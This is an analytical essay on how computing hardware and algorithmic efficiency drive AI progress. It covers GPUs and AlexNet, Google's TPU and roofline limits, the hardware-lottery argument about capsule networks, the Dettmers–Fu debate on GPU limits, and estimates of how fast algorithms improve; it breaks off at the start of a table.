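These corrected figures, from 5 to 19, are still above Intel's average of 2.5. That average includes work unlike neural networks, such as searching a database. The program by Cireşan and colleagues probably suited a graphics card especially well. It adjusted its weights after every image, so it had to fetch 12 million of them from memory again for the next one. Fetching that much data makes memory bandwidth important, and Catanzaro and colleagues wrote that graphics cards typically had over ten times the bandwidth of a CPU.

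So a good GPU was probably between a few times and twenty times faster than a well-programmed CPU. At a tenth of the GPU's speed, the best digit network would have taken nearly seven weeks to train. That is slow but possible, so a shortage of computing power doesn't fully explain why nobody had tried it. Cireşan and colleagues wondered why there was no literature on training really big plain networks.

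### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve cards

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) at Google and Stanford used ordinary processors to train a much larger network, with a billion weights. Training on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. They then looked for units that responded to particular objects. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, although always answering "not a face" would have scored 64.8%.

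Le and colleagues also tried other learning methods on the same number of machines for the same three days. None produced a unit that scored above 72.5% on faces, so the choice of method made a difference of at least nine percentage points on equal hardware.

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment with graphics cards. They could train a billion-weight network in a couple of days on three machines with four cards each. In a version with 1.8 billion weights, the unit that detected faces scored 88.2% on a very similar test.

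When 12 cards replaced 16,000 cores, each card did the work of over 1,300 cores. But by Intel's measurements a card was only about as fast as ten cores, and even a card 100 times as fast as a four-core chip would match only 400. The rest of the reduction must have come from how the machines worked together. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying the gradients for 250 million weights over an ordinary office network would take at least 8 seconds, while their cards could compute those gradients in milliseconds per image. They bought much faster network equipment and gave each card its own region of the picture, so that the cards had fewer numbers to exchange.

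They also changed the neural network to suit the cards. Their first program reached 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of over a trillion. They then grouped the network's units into blocks, with every unit in a block receiving the same patch of the image. This turned irregular arithmetic into ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 890 billion operations a second. Researchers later used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds partly because it suits the available chips.

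Coates and colleagues then trained a network with 11.2 billion weights on up to 64 cards, and it did worse than the smaller one:

| Best unit for | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 73.0% | 69.4% |

They expected adjusting the settings to help somewhat, but said they had not found a design that made good use of the extra size. Computing power was no longer what limited this method.

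### AlexNet

The network that won the 2012 contest is now known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with an annual contest. The main score was the "top-5" error, the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. A 2016 blog post with the same title as the paper gives AlexNet's error on the 2010 test pictures as 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier method. In the 2012 contest, AlexNet's error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

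Most of AlexNet's design was old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used a convolutional network with back-propagation to read handwritten postal codes in 1989. Researchers had been enlarging their training sets with altered copies of images for years, and Scherer and Behnke had already run convolutional networks on graphics cards. Other researchers had also tried AlexNet's type of unit before, which outputs zero when its summed input is negative and otherwise outputs the sum. Networks with these units train faster than those with the S-shaped functions that most earlier networks used.

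The newest part was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers during each training step, so that units cannot rely too much on one another. Krizhevsky and colleagues found it "very effective" against overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training examples without learning to recognise new ones. AlexNet was at serious risk of overfitting because its training labels carried far too little information to determine its 60 million weights. Each label was a choice among 1,000 and so carried about ten bits, which gives about 12 million bits for all 1.2 million labels.

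A network of AlexNet's size would probably have memorised a smaller dataset, such as the 24,300 pictures Scherer and Behnke had trained on or MNIST's 60,000 small images of ten digits. ImageNet supplied over a thousand labelled photographs for each of its thousand categories, enough for a large network to learn from with the help of dropout and altered copies of the photographs.

The graphics cards made a network of this size practical. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that its size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait. If one card was as fast as 2.5 to 40 CPUs, training on a single CPU would have taken between four weeks and 14 months. Finding a good design would also have required many such runs.

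The fast arithmetic mattered most for the five convolutional layers. Each had no more than 1% of the weights, yet removing any one made the results worse. A convolutional layer applies its few weights at many positions in the picture, so it needs little memory but a lot of computation.

It makes little sense to divide the credit for AlexNet's success among the GPUs, the data and the ideas, because more of one could do little to make up for a lack of another. With less data, the large network would have overfitted, and with slower machines, nobody would have trained it. The experiments of Le and colleagues suggest that the method mattered even when data and computing power were plentiful.

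Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve simply with faster GPUs and larger data sets. By 2014 a network with 19 layers had cut the top-5 error to 7.5%, and by 2015 a combination of networks with up to 152 layers had reached 3.57%, according to the blog post. This took more computation, but faster GPUs alone would not have been enough, because very deep networks were hard to train until researchers added connections that let signals skip layers.

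### Old ideas on faster machines

Even with AlexNet's complete method and data, training it on $1,000 worth of computers in 1989 would have taken between 600 and 120,000 years. The two graphics cards that trained it in 2012 cost about the same amount. This calculation uses an estimate by Cireşan and colleagues that the computing power a euro could buy had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade, which amounts to a factor of between 40,000 and 8 million over 23 years. Spending a million dollars in 1989 would have cut the training time to between seven months and 120 years, if the machines could have divided the work perfectly.

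For photographs, McCarthy was right in 1976, when the method was still missing, but Moravec was right by 1989, when the main ideas were available and progress depended largely on computing power and data. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that advances in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". That is reasonable for recognising images with labelled examples, at least over the two decades after 1989. It does not follow for tasks where nobody yet has a method that works on a small scale.

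The right old idea is also easy to recognise once it has succeeded. Graphics cards made support vector machines, deep belief networks and sparse coding much faster too, but none of these became the basis of later image recognition. Raina and colleagues chose to speed up deep belief networks and sparse coding because they seemed promising in 2009, and the running times did not show that convolutional networks would do better.

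## Do specialised chips bring AGI closer, and how much more can they give?

The Nvidia cards used to train AlexNet were designed for video games, so part of each card did work that neural networks don't need. Once neural networks brought in enough money to justify designing chips for them, companies could leave those parts out. The saving depends on programs mostly doing one kind of calculation, so a specialised chip brings AGI closer only if an AGI needs that calculation.

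### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers began discussing specialised chips in 2006 but decided against them because the few programs that could have used one ran almost free on spare capacity in Google's data centres. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech recognition networks would force it to double those data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip Google made in response. The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) took 15 months from design to deployment. It only ran networks that had already been trained, and Google bought GPUs to train them.

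One saving came from using fewer bits for each number. Training at the time relied on floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values. A finished network usually works well enough if engineers round its weights to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Multiplying two of these integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers. For addition, the savings are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area.

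The TPU also saved energy by reading memory less often, because fetching a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it. The chip passes each number through a grid of simple cells called a systolic array. For example, a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units, A and B, needs a grid of four cells, with A's two weights in the left column and B's in the right.

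1. x₁ enters the top left cell, which multiplies it by A's first weight.
2. The product moves down to the bottom left cell just as x₂ enters there. The cell multiplies x₂ by A's second weight and adds the product from above, which completes A's sum. Meanwhile x₁ has moved right, and the top right cell multiplies it by B's first weight.
3. x₂ moves right. The bottom right cell multiplies it by B's second weight and adds the product from above, which completes B's sum.

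The next example follows one step behind, so no cell has to wait once the grid is full. The TPU's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns. In each clock cycle it reads 256 numbers and does 65,536 multiplications, each with an addition. At 700 million cycles a second, that makes:

65,536 cells × 2 operations × 700 million cycles = 92 trillion operations per second

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with the Intel processor and Nvidia GPU that Google was using in the same data centers:

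| Per chip | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 662 mm² | 561 mm² | at most 331 mm² |
| Peak operations per second | 2.6 trillion (8-bit) | 2.8 trillion (floating-point) | 92 trillion (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Speed on Google's mix of networks | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU was therefore about 15 times as fast as the GPU. A server with TPUs also did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a server with K80s, or 25 to 29 times as much without counting the power used by the ordinary processors in both servers.

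These are Google's measurements of its own chip, and some of its choices favoured the TPU. Google had good reason to switch off the K80's boost mode, since the extra heat would have meant fewer cards in each server, but the mode would have raised the GPU's peak speed by about half. Response deadlines mattered even more. For one network, developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could meet this only by handling 16 requests at a time, which limited it to 37% of its top speed, while the TPU handled 200 at a time and reached 80%. The TPU was 17 times as fast as the GPU with the deadline and only about 8 times as fast without it. Training has no such deadline, so a specialised chip's advantage there could well be smaller.

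A fifteenfold gain makes a great difference to a company's costs but is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation an AGI needs. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain alone covers a factor of 10,000.

### When memory sets the speed

On paper the TPU could do 33 times as many operations a second as the K80, more than twice its measured advantage. Engineers find the reason for such gaps with a roofline calculation, which compares the limit set by arithmetic with the limit set by memory bandwidth:

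speed = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (bytes per second × operations per byte)

The number of operations per byte depends on the program. In a fully connected layer, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example. A program that processes 200 examples together therefore does 200 of these multiply-adds for every weight it fetches, and at 8 bits each weight is one byte. The TPU can fetch 34 billion bytes a second, so its limit for this program is:

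34 billion bytes × 200 multiply-adds × 2 operations = 13.6 trillion operations per second

The same calculation works for all six networks that Jouppi and colleagues tested:

| Network | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Roofline limit (trillion operations/s) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Fully connected, second | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Recurrent, first | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
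| Recurrent, second | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional, first | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Convolutional, second | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

Memory limited the first four networks, which made up about 90% of the TPU's work. Convolutional networks in principle reuse each weight often enough to keep the cells busy. The second convolutional network fell far short of this because many of its layers were too small to fill the grid and its fully connected layers stalled while weights loaded.

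Jouppi and colleagues then used a model of the chip to work out what would have made it faster. Giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would have made it 3.9 times as fast on Google's mix of networks, or 3.2 times after allowing for the time spent exchanging data with its host. Raising the clock speed by half made almost no difference on average, and enlarging the grid to 512 × 512 cells made average performance slightly worse. For example, one recurrent network used tables of 600 × 600 weights. The existing grid processed each table in nine pieces, which took 18 microseconds. The larger grid needed only four pieces, but each took four times as long to load, so the total rose to 32 microseconds.

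Byrnes's reader raised the same problem about running a single mind on one card. A language model writing for one user does about one multiply-add per weight for each token, which would use less than 0.1% of the first TPU's arithmetic capacity. Serving hundreds of users at once uses far more of that capacity, which lowers the cost of each answer but doesn't make any answer arrive sooner.

### Why earlier AI machines failed

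Companies were building computers for AI decades before the TPU. In the 1980s, Symbolics and others sold Lisp machines, workstations designed to run Lisp programs. In 1985, Thinking Machines introduced the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Japan's government spent the decade on its Fifth Generation project, which built parallel computers for logic programming. General-purpose computers overtook all of these machines.

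Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gives an economic explanation for why specialised chips struggled to compete. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and ordinary processors kept getting faster in the meantime. If they doubled in speed every two years, a specialised chip that was three times as fast when work on it began would have almost no lead three years later. One that started with a tenfold lead would still be about 3.5 times as fast, but ordinary processors would catch up within another four years. Few customers wanted such machines, so their makers struggled to pay for the next version. Thinking Machines, one such maker, went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out.

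The machines were also mostly built for the wrong programs. Hooker writes that the Connection Machine and the Fifth Generation computers favoured logic programming in Lisp and Prolog, which suited hand-written rules much better than neural networks. This mismatch is a more serious problem for AGI than a lack of customers, because engineers can't design a chip for an algorithm that hasn't been found.

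Google avoided both problems. When it began work on the TPU, neural networks were already recognising speech for millions of people, so the company knew which calculation to speed up and had a use for the chips. General-purpose processors were also improving more slowly by then, so a special chip could keep its lead longer.

### Wafers, spikes and single-model chips

The roofline calculation helps explain what chip designers are now trying. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras keeps it whole, which leaves room for much more memory next to the arithmetic units. The *‘AI hardware’ directory*, a reading list by the writer Gwern Branwen, includes a 2025 announcement in which Cerebras claims the world's fastest service for a 70-billion-weight model from DeepSeek. The claim is plausible because nearby memory is fast, but it comes from the company itself. It also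 concerns only the speed of answers, which may not reflect their cost.

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons that send occasional spikes, and they save energy because each neuron does little computation between spikes. This design suits a brain-like program better than a transformer, which multiplies large tables of numbers at every step. In 2020 Hooker listed neuromorphic computing among the research directions that lack funding because they have no immediate commercial use. No laboratory has announced a leading language model trained on such a chip.

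The most specialised chip a company could build would be for just one model. The main problem is that the model could be superseded before the chip is ready. If a designer had started on a chip for GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and worked as fast as Google did on the TPU, the chip would have been ready in November 2026, two months after GPT-6 Astra came out. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip pays for itself only if people use it for the same purpose for more than three years. A chip for all transformers is less risky, though it saves less.

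Nvidia itself seems to expect more variety in chips. In The MAD Podcast's *Dylan Patel* (2026), Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says competitors would beat Nvidia on cost and performance if it made only its main chip. He thinks this is why Nvidia wanted Groq, which makes chips for running models.

### The hardware lottery and capsule networks

Hooker is mainly concerned with how specialised chips affect research. An idea wins her "hardware lottery" because it suits the available hardware, and it may be no better than the ideas that lose. In her account, neural networks were losing until GPUs arrived. She worries that chips built for neural networks make it more expensive to try anything else. If AGI needs a different kind of program, specialisation could delay it.

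Her present-day example is the capsule network, introduced by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. An ordinary unit outputs one number, while a capsule outputs several, which together form a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that some object or part is in the picture, and its direction describes properties such as position and angle. Capsules for parts are supposed to pass their output to capsules for the whole objects they belong to, such as from a nose to a face. A procedure called routing by agreement chooses the connections separately for every picture:

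1. Each lower capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the layer above.
2. Each upper capsule takes a weighted sum of these predictions.
3. Predictions that agree with the sum get more weight, and the procedure repeats.

Accelerators are poorly suited to this. In a network with 16 capsules per layer and eight numbers per capsule, every pair of capsules in neighbouring layers has its own table of 8 × 8 weights. If a program handled these tables one at a time, each would fill only 64 of the TPU's 65,536 cells. The rounds of routing must also run one after another. Hooker reports that capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. She relies on Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), which argues that engineers keep perfecting a few large, inflexible routines and so make unusual ideas harder to explore. According to Colyer's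 summary of the same name (2019), ideas outside the mainstream lose so much performance that researchers are discouraged from trying them.

Slow hardware could explain why capsule networks never worked well on large collections of photographs. *Fast Inference in Capsule Networks Using Accumulated Routing Coefficients* (2019) suggests that deeper versions may have required too much computation to build. But capsule networks also have problems at a small scale, where speed hardly matters.

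In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues trained 121 versions of a capsule network on small pictures. In one experiment, networks with four routing layers of 16 capsules each classified distorted handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Capsule networks are designed to work out which parts belong to which object. In the second and third layers, however, the routing varied so little between pictures that a capsule effectively had fewer than two destinations, so the networks were not doing this. In the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 capsules were still active. The researchers trace this to vanishing gradients, meaning that the corrections during training become too small to teach some capsules anything. When they shifted or rotated a picture, the lengths of the vectors changed, although only their directions should have.

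Mitterreiter and colleagues also report that the best capsule network named the right object in 60% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 90% for the best conventional networks. The small experiments are better evidence than this gap that the algorithm was at fault, because the conventional networks had years of tuning and far more computing power. Hooker's explanation could still be partly right, since researchers with faster programs might have found a way to fix the routing. However, they published at least half a dozen other routing methods despite the slow programs, and some researchers found that removing the routing made a network better at handling distorted pictures.

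So capsule networks are a weak example, although Hooker's broader point may still be right. The best examples would be ideas that nobody pursued, which are hard to find. She acknowledges that nobody can easily tell how an idea would have done on different hardware.

There is better evidence that chips influence the details of successful models. On Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that TPUs struggle to run it. Ideas can also change the chips. Hooker complained in 2020 that hardware did not support some ways of storing weights with fewer bits. Dettmers, who made the high estimate of the brain's computation in 2015, later worked out which low-precision formats are most efficient for running models, and he says Nvidia built all of his findings into its Blackwell chips. But his findings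 improved networks that already had millions of users, and an unproven alternative would have much more trouble getting chips designed for it.

### Dettmers on the end of GPU progress

Dettmers now thinks these improvements are nearly exhausted, arguing in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that chips are close to their physical limits.

Dettmers first argues that useful computation has to bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient but help much less with moving the data. For example, a processor's small and large caches use the same kind of memory, but the large ones are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic units. He says it would be easy to build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but its memory could never supply data fast enough.

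Nvidia's GPUs support his claim. A K80 could do about 9 multiply-adds in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, and an H100 can do about 300. Part of the increase comes from lower precision, since a number took up four bytes on the K80 and can take up one on the H100. But even per number fetched, the ratio rose from about 36 to 300, so arithmetic speed grew roughly eight times as much as the rate at which memory could supply numbers.

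Dettmers claims that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. He attributes the later gains to features that designers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, units for multiplying matrices, faster memory stacked beside the chip, circuits that move data in bulk, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements in the connections between chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers bases his conclusion about AI on scaling laws, under which each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the resources used. He argues that exponentially better GPUs used to offset this growth, but that without them the cost rises exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He rejects the idea that a superintelligence could escape this limit by designing better chips, because he thinks there is little left to improve.

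Dettmers is probably right about precision. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. But he cites no data for the 2018 peak, and Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 contradicts it. He could reply that much of this growth came from the features on his list. However, SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's B300 can do over 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the B200, which already used 4-bit numbers, so that gain did not require a further cut in precision. It is a gain in peak arithmetic, though, which Dettmers considers the least useful thing to improve. His list of six one-off features in about eight years is also weak evidence that no more will be found.

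His argument about cost has a bigger problem, because better chips never cancelled most of the growth in computation. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, laboratories have to supply the rest, mainly by spending more:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times as much each year

If chips stopped improving altogether, spending would have to grow fivefold a year instead of 3.4-fold. A laboratory that could afford to increase its spending 100-fold would reach that limit in a little under three years instead of a little under four. So even if Dettmers is entirely right about GPUs, the laboratory would lose about one year of growth.

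The claim in Dettmers's title also depends on his definition of AGI. He says a true AGI must do physical work too, and he expects robots to have a limited effect because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. That argument doesn't apply if AGI only has to do cognitive work. A month later he wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, should produce more than 90% of code and text, with people directing them.

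### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply the same month. *Research POV* (2025), the company's summary, reports his argument that laboratories waste most of the hardware they already have. Large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% utilisation, and systems that answer users often stay below 10%. Together AI sells computing services and has an interest in this view, but anyone can check the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

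DeepSeek reported that its main training run processed 14.8 trillion tokens, used 37 billion weights for each token, and took 2.664 million GPU hours. At 6 FLOP per weight per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing by the number of GPU seconds gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 17%. The same speed is about 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. Fu's figure is about right, but utilisation looks low partly because the chip's peak doubled when Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic.

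Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 20% would make training at most five times as fast. That equals one year of growth in compute at recent rates. Doubling utilisation to 40% is more realistic and equals about five months of growth. By Dettmers's standards, higher utilisation is another one-off gain.

When models answer users, 5% utilisation leaves a larger possible gain, a factor of 20, but much of it may be out of reach because memory limits speed. On the TPU, the first recurrent network used only 4% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, yet by the roofline calculation it ran at 85% of the speed that memory allowed. Better programming could not have made it much faster unless the network did more work per byte read from memory.

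Some methods do change that. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, so each weight the chip fetches serves several tokens. Fu's team works on this, according to the description of The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), in which he and Dettmers debated their essays. Their positions are closer than their essays' titles suggest, since Dettmers says moving data is the bottleneck and Fu's methods mostly work by moving less of it.

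Fu also argues that released models reflect old hardware, because laboratories must buy and install chips and then train on them for months. In *GTC 2025 recap*, Lockwood (2025) describes seeing this delay at Nvidia's March conference. The company filled the exhibition hall with its new GB300 systems, but smaller AI companies talked about the H100 and H200, and scientists still mostly used the older A100. He guessed that the broader AI market might wait a year for Blackwell. The wait is presumably shorter for the largest laboratories, since some of the most prominent talks were already about using Blackwell.

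Old chips may also limit the size of new models. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that running a large model cheaply requires a group of closely linked chips with enough memory. A laboratory might therefore train a larger model on its first new chips but wait for more of them before offering it to everyone. One reader doubted this because DeepSeek spreads its model over at least 320 GPUs to generate answers. Such a delay only postpones the effect of a slowdown in chip progress. If GPUs stopped improving today, models would keep benefiting from the latest ones for a year or two before catching up with the hardware.

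The models of 2026 fit Fu's view better than Dettmers's so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose 16 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, about its earlier rate, although Dettmers had suggested that Google's then-latest Gemini model might mark the start of a plateau. This doesn't refute his forecast of one or two more years of scaling, which runs until the end of 2026 or 2027.

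Much of the improvement could also have come from better methods rather than newer chips. Dettmers points out that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai came close to the best models with far less hardware. He writes that large stocks of chips become "a liability and not an asset" if software improves models more than scaling does.

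## How much progress comes from better algorithms rather than more computation?

To compare better software with more chips, researchers divide the training compute an old method needs to reach a given level of performance by the compute a new method needs. If the old method takes 10²² FLOP to reach some test score and the new one takes 10²¹, switching to the new method is equivalent to having ten times as much compute. Algorithmic progress in this sense usually includes better training data as well as better programs.

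Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and another with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and the compute needed for any given score falls threefold each year. Then:

- Compute factor: 10²⁵ ÷ 10²³ = 100
- Algorithm factor: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81
- Growth in effective compute: 100 × 81 = 8,100

The gains from compute (a factor of 100) and algorithms (a factor of 81) multiply, so people usually compare their logarithms, which are 2 and about 1.9. By this measure, compute accounts for 51% of the total gain and algorithms for 49%.

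Nobody is likely to check such a figure directly, because that would mean training a model with the 2020 method using 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than xAI used for Grok 4, to see whether it matched the 2024 model. Researchers have to estimate the figure from smaller runs, or from models that other people trained for other reasons.

### The first estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and less arithmetic per image. The size of the gain depends partly on AlexNet's inefficient training, which took about 90 passes through the images. If it had stopped after 62, the gain would have been 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* cites a later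 study of computer vision that estimated efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8 to 6.

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law that allowed for improvement over time to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or fell nearly threefold a year. Over the whole period it fell about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 38% of the gain and compute for 62%.

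The fit assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this "clearly false". If the developers with the best methods also trained the largest models, the effects of better methods and larger models are hard to separate with the formula. The economist Parker Whitfill, co-author of the study of compute and research labour at AI companies, argued that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be up to nine times slower.

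### Six times a year or sixty?

Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Their formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

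Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the method and data. To find k, they needed models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly fall in the compute needed:

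e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but it is sensitive to k because k appears in an exponent. Using k from Llama 2 alone (0.20) gives fourfold, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone (0.12) gives twentyfold. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

These figures also give a rough split between algorithms and compute. Frontier capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year. If better methods and data would have added 0.297 units a year with compute held fixed, they account for 54% of the rise. But that contribution could be between 0.1 and 0.5 units, so their share could be between about 18% and 91%.

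The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI set several score levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, it took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels MIRI trusted most was 57-fold, which it rounded to 60.

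Much of the difference comes from what each group measured. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly the computation needed to match a model of a certain quality falls once somebody has built one. The sixfold figure concerns the most capable models of their time. Catching up is easier, partly because followers know the result is possible, and partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, but MIRI kept them.

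Distillation can make it look as if progress took less compute than it did. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. A graph of training compute would show a 33-fold improvement. But DistilBERT was trained using BERT, so someone starting from scratch would have needed 103% of BERT's training compute.

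MIRI's method also uses the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so it is sensitive to errors in the compute estimates and to inefficient early models. At one level, its trend line for the compute required fell 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute. Algorithms could not plausibly have improved that much in a week. Epoch AI found a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

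These cases explain only part of the result. In MIRI's post, leaving out Grok 3 and another expensive model lowered the weighted figure from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16. MIRI also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold fall in a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it saved training compute partly by using more compute to run. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, criticised the method in the comments on the post but agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up.

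Catch-up rates matter most for estimating how soon a small company could copy an AGI. They are less relevant to when the first AGI arrives, because nobody will have a finished AGI to learn from. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of tenfold a year for overall software progress, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

### Taking a transformer apart

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, which is hard to believe because the two networks have such similar designs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of such gains by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold improvement from the separate gains that make it up.

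Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. The improvements included a different function inside each unit, a newer way to record the order of words, and a better procedure for adjusting the weights. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

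Researchers compared a modern transformer, with all the improvements combined, to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the recurrent network that was standard in language modelling before the transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed only 7.9 times less. Presumably some of the improvements fix the same weaknesses, so a laboratory that already has one gains less from the next.

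Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data, brought the total to:

7.9 × 2 (experts) × 3 (data) × 1.6 (splitting text into tokens) ≈ 76

That is 290 times short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 29 million. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the amounts of compute typical of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the extended curves give even an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

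They identified one other change whose value grows with scale. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion, which is now called the Chinchilla rule, after their model. The two rules give similar results at the small scales Kaplan's group tested, but the older rule wastes more and more compute as models grow. By 2023, switching to the newer rule reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7.

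| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
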